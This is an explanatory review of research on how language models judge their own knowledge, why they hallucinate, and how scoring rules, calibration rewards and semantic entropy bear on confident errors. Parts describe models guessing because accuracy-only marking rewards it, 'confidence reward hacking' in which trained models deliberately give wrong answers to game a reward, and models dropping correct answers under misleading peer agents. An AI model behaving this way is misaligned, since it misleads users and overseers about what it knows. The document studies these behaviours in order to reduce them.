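People often sense that they know a name before they can recall it, and psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrow the term for a model's judgement, before answering, of whether it can answer, without assuming that the model feels anything. They ask whether the model can answer the question correctly and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

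$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Like P(IK), this is a judgement about capability, but Fu and colleagues studied what happens to it when the model's knowledge changes. Developers often train a finished model on new facts. If the model judged its ability directly from what it knows, learning a fact should also make it report that it can now answer questions about it.

Fu and colleagues taught new facts to six sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six of them $J$ became worse at separating the questions the model could answer from those it could not. The largest drop was in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Some models began to deny knowing things they had just learned. The larger Qwen models lost less of their ability to separate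 the two kinds of question, but shifted towards claiming to know things they did not.

A further round of training on the yes-or-no judgement reversed the damage, raising the AUROC of all seven models above its original level while preserving most of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers corrupted a model's processing of a question and restored it one layer at a time, the judgement recovered mainly in layers about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had located the recall of facts at around one-third. These results fit the idea that knowing something and judging that one knows it are partly separate processes in these models, and that training can change one without updating the other.

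Qwen2.5-7B's judgement became firmer as it wrote out more of its solution to a mathematics problem, with $J$ moving closer to 0 or 1. But Fu and colleagues compared $J$ with the model's own final "yes" or "no", not with whether the solution was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added certainty was justified.

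## Rare facts and rewarded guesses: why confident errors persist

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and explains it in two parts. Pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains none, and the usual way of scoring tests gives developers little reason to train models to stop guessing.

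### Recognising errors and writing them

Kalai and colleagues first compare writing statements with judging them. They define a quiz called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to label each plausible statement as valid or an error. Half the items are valid statements from the training text, drawn as often as they occur there. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ members. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model would write it with a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes, then

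$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

When the last two terms are small, the model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges quiz items. The proof covers the two ways of misjudging an item separately.

If the rule accepts an error, the model would write that error with probability above $1/|E|$, while the quiz contains it with probability only $1/(2|E|)$. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$.

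The rule may also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. For this case, the proof needs a form of calibration. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the training text that is made up of statements below the threshold and the share of the model's output that is. If $\delta$ is zero, the model writes low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training text. At most $|V|$ of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid statements can make up only a little of this output and the rest must be errors.

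The same bound holds for answers to questions, where $V$ and $E$ are now the valid and wrong answers to one question. A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If a model misjudged 15% of the quiz and $\delta$ were 0.01, at least 28% of its answers would be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect pretrained models to be calibrated. $\delta$ equals the rate at which the training penalty would start to fall if the model rescaled all its probabilities above the threshold by a single factor, and a fully trained model should have little left to gain from that rescaling.

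The bound makes no assumption about how the model works, and it links errors in the text a model generates to whatever makes statements hard to classify. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a rule, but some models have trouble applying it. When researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models typically receive such a word as a few fragments (D, EEP, SEE and K, for example), not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and correctly found one D. A birthday can't be worked out this way, because nothing else about a person reveals it.

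### Facts that appear once

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern somebody whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. We can estimate how often a further statement from the same sources would concern somebody new by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the other 999 cover the same person. They don't for the 200 one-off statements, so roughly 20% of further statements should be about new people. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

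For the people missing from its training text, a model can only pick a date, with one chance in 365 of being right, or say that it doesn't know. Pretraining teaches it to give dates as often as its sources do, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be wrong. More exactly, if $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and $N$ is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

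$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

With a billion examples, $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19%. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts 12 percentage points, and the minimum drops to about 8%.

A model could memorise all 200 one-off birthdays and the bound would still apply, because their number is used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models get the one-off facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that remembers every birthday in its training text and picks random dates for the rest. Its error rate is close to $s$, so the bound can't be much improved.

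The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, and the text may include many "I don't know"s. Removing falsehoods from real training text would therefore not prevent these errors, though models also copy some of the falsehoods that real text contains.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the theorem that covered neither questions nor abstention. Their example of a fact the bound applies to is that a certain person had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, because rules determine the answers. The theorem also doesn't explain invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. The bound should mostly not apply to books and articles, since even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs and in several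 indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many titles.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice, because the 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of real training text. It concerns only facts with no pattern. Many facts that a text never mentions are partly predictable from others, so a model can guess them better than chance. For example, it can guess a person's first language from where they grew up.

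The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread, because "calibrated" here means that the model's output matches its training text. A model that says "I don't know" far more often than people write it has a large $\delta$, but it can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The proof does not show that a model must choose between avoiding errors and being honest about its confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only in pretrained models, so post-training could in principle remove it.

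### How marking rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even when $p$ is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers out of ten, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

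A model that is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a one-in-five chance on each of the others scores 60 with no errors if it abstains on those 40. If it guesses, it averages a score of 68 with 32 errors, so a ranking by accuracy places guessing above abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised account published in *Nature*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on it than the later GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

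The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. For a chosen threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The last three columns of the table give the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence, assuming the confidence is accurate.

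| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. A model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure gains half a point.

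Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam uses or has used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues build on the idea by suggesting that tests state the penalty openly, because a model can't set the right level of caution without that information. They also suggest adding penalties to mainstream benchmarks, because existing hallucination tests have little effect if every other test rewards guessing.

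The weakest step in this part of the argument is the claim that the way tests are marked affects how models behave. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, cautions that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. They are supposed to affect models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the problem it accounts for. The right-or-wrong rewards described in the previous section, by contrast, act on a model directly during training.

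### Telling models the penalty

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's usual answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the questions stated no marking rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers then added a marking rule to each question, with penalties for wrong answers equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The safeguard then improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining made no sense when the penalty was zero, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, which makes that result less informative.

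Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 90%. A program that always said "I don't know" would have scored zero, which is higher than any of the four. Telling a model the penalty changes its behaviour but doesn't give it an accurate sense of when it is right.

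Models also differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Live in the Future, a technology website, lists rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5, all models from earlier in 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% and abstained on 6%. With one point deducted per error, that comes to 20 points per 100 questions. With three points deducted, the same answers would come to about −54, though GPT-5.5 might have abstained more if it had been told of the higher penalty.

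### Training with a calibration reward

A fixed penalty teaches a model one level of caution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state its confidence $q$ after each answer, and based the reward on both. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

or correctness minus the squared error in the Brier score. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

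If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as for the forecaster in the first section. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q = p$. That reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

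Not every reward for honest confidence has this second property. With the squared error alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets zero, which is better. Adding a point for correctness removes the temptation, but it isn't enough if the logarithmic penalty takes the place of the squared error. The expected reward for an honest answer would then be

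$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. On any question harder than that, the absurd answer would pay better.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that this reward and the threshold penalties belong to one family. Imagine that the model sits a separate exam for every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Its stated confidence $q$ commits it to answer in the exams where $t$ is below $q$ and to abstain in the others. If each exam has the weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

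$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

These are exactly the rewards that Damani and colleagues used. In effect, their method trains a model on all the penalties at once.

To test the method, Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model, one with a reward for correctness alone and the other with the combined reward. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the models on six other sets of questions covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

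| Questions | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | Pretrained only | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six other sets | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
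| Six other sets | Combined reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The copy trained only for correctness has a Brier score and an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed almost 100% confidence every time would produce the same figures. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26 and almost the same accuracy.

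This comparison is the best evidence here that rewards matter, because the two copies began as the same model and trained on the same questions. However, only the copy with the combined reward had learned to write an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a figure. Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA to separate the effect of this analysis from that of the reward. Asking the correctness-trained copy for an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and telling the other copy to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

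The method worked less well on unfamiliar questions, where the ECE was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidence figures that added up to more than 100%. Although the reward made the model's confidence match its accuracy better on average, its AUROC of 0.69 shows that it was still only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

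### Later attempts

Small changes to the reward can reintroduce the incentive to be wrong. If the squared error counts double, for example, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. Tan and colleagues call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards are immune to it. A reward that uses the squared error is immune only if the error's weight is at most 1. In their experiments on question answering and mathematics, models trained with vulnerable rewards learned to give wrong answers to some questions, while models trained with immune rewards resisted this. Some immune rewards penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence and others do the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less.

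Training a model to follow whatever confidence threshold $t$ a user puts in the prompt has been harder. An earlier attempt gave rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, but the model hallucinated about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the results by their standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". The rewards are −9 and 0 when $t$ is 0.9, and about −0.11 and 0 when $t$ is 0.1. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. In the earlier method, the penalty's size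 could affect training only when a group included right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. With a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% now increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

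A version with 30 billion parameters abstained much more effectively on some subjects than on others. When it had to answer everything, it solved 27% of the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the problems it attempted met the threshold at all ten levels tested. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, it was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer everything, and its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points when it could abstain. A model that was right 8.3% of the time at every threshold would have fallen short by 37.5 points, so the answers it gave were hardly more reliable than the ones it withheld.

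Training still reduced the harm from wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified, because the model answered less often. He et al. awarded $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, and the model's average score was −0.13, compared with −0.31 for a model trained on correctness alone. Abstaining every time would have scored zero. They suggest that errors on such questions usually come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder for a model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model recalling an obscure date has almost no working to judge, whereas it has some when solving a mathematics problem.

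### Retrieval, abstention and inevitability

Looking up missing facts reduces hallucination, but if a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess. In the HotpotQA experiment, the copy trained for correctness alone kept reporting near-certainty even though two-thirds of its questions lacked a necessary paragraph. *CalibraRL* (2026) addresses this by training models to answer from supplied documents or say "I don't know", and it measures confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

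Abstention avoids the pretraining bound completely, but how many correct answers are lost depends on how well the model can tell which answers to withhold. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that developers face a dilemma, because teaching a model to say "I don't know" may make it withhold things it does know, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess. The simulation by Yona and colleagues in the first section shows how large the loss of correct answers can be.

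In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is unavoidable for every possible language model. One of their proofs lists all models and all questions, then defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs, so any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often.

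These proofs don't allow for abstention, so they don't refute Kalai and colleagues. The first counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the second allows only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues discuss refusing to answer, but treat it as a sign that the model is incomplete. They show that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept when they say some questions will always be unanswerable. The first proof also defines the truth to contradict each model, so it can't show how often a model will fail on questions people actually ask.

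A more practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real answers don't always fit into right, wrong and "I don't know". Their analysis counts a biography with one false date as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. The right penalty also depends on how the answer will be used, since a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model can also express doubt by being less specific. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly informative answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but the proposed marking scheme has no obvious score for it.

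## Measuring doubt by comparing repeated answers

Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, a developer can ask it the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday. Each date looked like a fact by itself, but anyone who saw all three would have known not to rely on any of them.

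The hard part is deciding when two answers disagree. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are worded differently but give the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure how much the answers vary in meaning rather than in wording. A family of similar methods now builds on their measure, semantic entropy.

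### How semantic entropy works

The model answers the question ten times. Another program then groups the answers by meaning, and a formula turns the group sizes into a single number.

The program sorts the answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. For most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgments agreed well with people's.

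If group $c$ has the probability $p_c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The full method calculates $p_c$ from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the group's share of the answers and performs about as well. Suppose a model gives somebody's year of birth as 1871 six times, 1872 three times and 1869 once. The entropy is

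$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all mean 1871 have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings have the maximum, $\ln 10$ or about 2.30. A count of strings would also give 2.30 to ten differently worded answers that all mean 1871, and so would confuse a model that is sure of the year with one that is guessing.

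Grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so it measured doubt where there was probably none. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* lists some later methods, such as kernel entropy and nearest-neighbour entropy, that avoid this all-or-nothing grouping by measuring how similar answers are. Entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers, as when a model is asked to name a French city.

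The groups can be summarised by their entropy or by the leading group's probability. Estienne and colleagues show that the best score depends on the penalty for errors. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty, the user needs only the leading group's probability, while entropy suits a logarithmic penalty. The two scores can rank doubt differently. Groups of 5 and 5 have an entropy of 0.69, while groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a higher entropy of 1.23, even though their leading answer has a larger share. The choice seems to matter little in practice. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested six models in two languages and found that the leading answer's share predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for entropy.

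### How many errors it finds

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They used 400 questions from each set. Some of the sets include reference passages, which they withheld because models with the passages made too few mistakes to study. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered in full sentences.

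Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the same calculation without grouping. P(True), with solved examples in the prompt, scored 0.698, and a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

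The method is meant to catch only confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant on one attempt and a different one on the next. The scores above include every kind of error, and semantic entropy still did best, so Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up a large part of these models' mistakes.

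Measuring doubt in longer texts takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions, with the original claim counted as one more answer to each. Regenerating each sentence instead didn't work, because the model might write about a person's family one time and career the next. The question method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also outperformed a version of P(True) overall, although P(True) did slightly better once the researchers discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

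P(True) improved with model size in the 2024 experiments and may since have caught up with entropy. In *Knowing Without Naming*, AUROC across eight combinations of model and language ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 for P(True) and from 0.73 to 0.81 for entropy.

### Errors that never vary

Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are true or false. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They put science and trivia questions to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and separated the errors that appeared in all 15 from the rest. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets.

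| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because an error repeated in every sample has zero entropy and a right answer can at best tie with it. The drop in the other two rows is more informative because neither method measures disagreement between samples. A falsehood that a model always repeats also tends to have a high token probability and to pass the model's own check.

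Comparing answers misses a larger share of a large model's errors than of a small one's. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied from answer to answer became much rarer as models grew, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

Other studies also found that a model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous sets of answers were wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement always correlated positively with correctness, but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gpt-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the other models' answers did, yet their agreement had the weakest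 correlation with correctness, at 0.20.

Training models to reason before answering may make the remaining errors harder to catch. It is difficult to test this by comparing different models, because they differ in so many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning from the same parameters. Each version answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. If $n$ of the eight answers are wrong, and $n_a$ of those are the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same is

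$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Four wrong answers, three of them identical, give $C = 6/12 = 0.5$. Average $C$ was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. $C$ also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. Without that restriction, problem difficulty might have explained the increase, because the problems that a model gets wrong when it reasons tend to be harder.

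Reasoning also prevents many errors. The share of problems on which most answers were wrong averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer errors, but agreement among the answers is a less reliable way to spot them.

In long texts, semantic entropy can miss an error that follows another error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured the semantic entropy of unsupported claims written by four sizes of Qwen3. It was 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in the run, probably because the model keeps producing continuations that fit a false statement once it is in the text.

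### Asking other models, and what each method costs

Every sample from a model comes from the same parameters, so resampling can't expose an error that those parameters reliably produce, but asking a different model might. Researchers can put the same question to a set of separately trained models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. They can build an ensemble of small networks by training the same design several times from different random starting points. Retraining a large language model several times would cost far too much for most purposes, so people usually compare existing models.

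Models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. In *Knowing Without Naming*, a predictor based on consensus among models had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, the best of the signals compared. But different developers train on much of the same text, so consensus among their models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' answers were fully independent.

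| Method | Extra work per question | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few more words | Text only | Often barely separates right from wrong |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities | Mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts |
| P(True) | One short query | Usually token probabilities | Needs solved examples to be well calibrated |
| Repeated sampling | About ten answers, plus grouping | Text only | Misses errors that never vary |
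| Ensemble | An answer from each model, plus grouping | Text from several models | Misses errors that the models share |

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that text-only methods work with commercial models whose internal numbers are hidden. But repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Sorting ten answers takes between 9 and 45 comparisons, each in two directions. Checking the 150 claims in the GPT-4 biographies took 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in all. Reasoning models need even more computation because each sample includes the model's reasoning.

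The cheaper signals are less dependable. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.59 in *Knowing Without Naming*. Token probabilities cost almost nothing, but Althoubi found that their meaning could reverse. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right when reasoning was off and a sign that it was wrong when reasoning was on. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that chose option D with practically no uncertainty in its token probabilities, although five samples covered all four options. (A model that sure of D would almost always repeat it under the same settings, so the samples probably came from a different prompt or a more random setting.)

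Giving more weight to the more confident answers seems to add little to a simple majority vote. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than the simple vote.

### Neighbouring questions and misleading company

Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a model will keep its answer after reading claims that contradict it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model had correctly named Marcelo Viana, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading messages in which other agents agreed on Palis. Over the whole set, misleading context reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

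Xu and colleagues suspected that an isolated fact would be easier to dislodge than one that fits with other things the model knows. They wrote about eight neighbouring questions for each of 2,000 facts, covering what the fact presupposes, what it implies and related subjects. If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency $p$ and neighbour $i$ with frequency $p_i$, the neighbour-consistency score is

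$$S = p \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \right)^{1/m}.$$

If a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, it scores 0.6. The ordinary average of the four rates is 0.7, so one weak neighbour lowers the score more than it would lower an average. A neighbour that the model never gets right makes the score zero.

The main experiments used facts on which four models had been perfectly consistent, and compared the top and bottom 35% by this score. After a single interference from simulated peers, accuracy was 81–88% on the high-scoring facts and 71–77% on the low-scoring ones. The gap grew as the pressure increased. When every peer gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 81% on high-scoring facts and 62% on low-scoring ones. Having one peer give the right answer raised both figures markedly. Misleading passages attributed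 to blogs, newspapers or academic papers also reduced accuracy more on low-scoring facts.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the damage in nearly every case, but asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer sometimes increased it. Across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring facts did not clearly shrink as model size increased.

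However, the neighbour test doesn't solve the problem of false answers that a model gives consistently. The experiments used only facts the model already had right, so they show which true answers are fragile but not how to detect unanimous answers that are false. Computing the score also requires the correct answers to the neighbouring questions. A version for unfamiliar questions would have to check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, and answers based on a well-developed misconception might pass.

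### The same 22 questions every day

People who use a chatbot normally see one answer and don't know what it would have said the day before. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

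Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Comparing answers from different days would reveal these failures. It might not reveal two other problems, because a chatbot can make the same mistake every day. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere.

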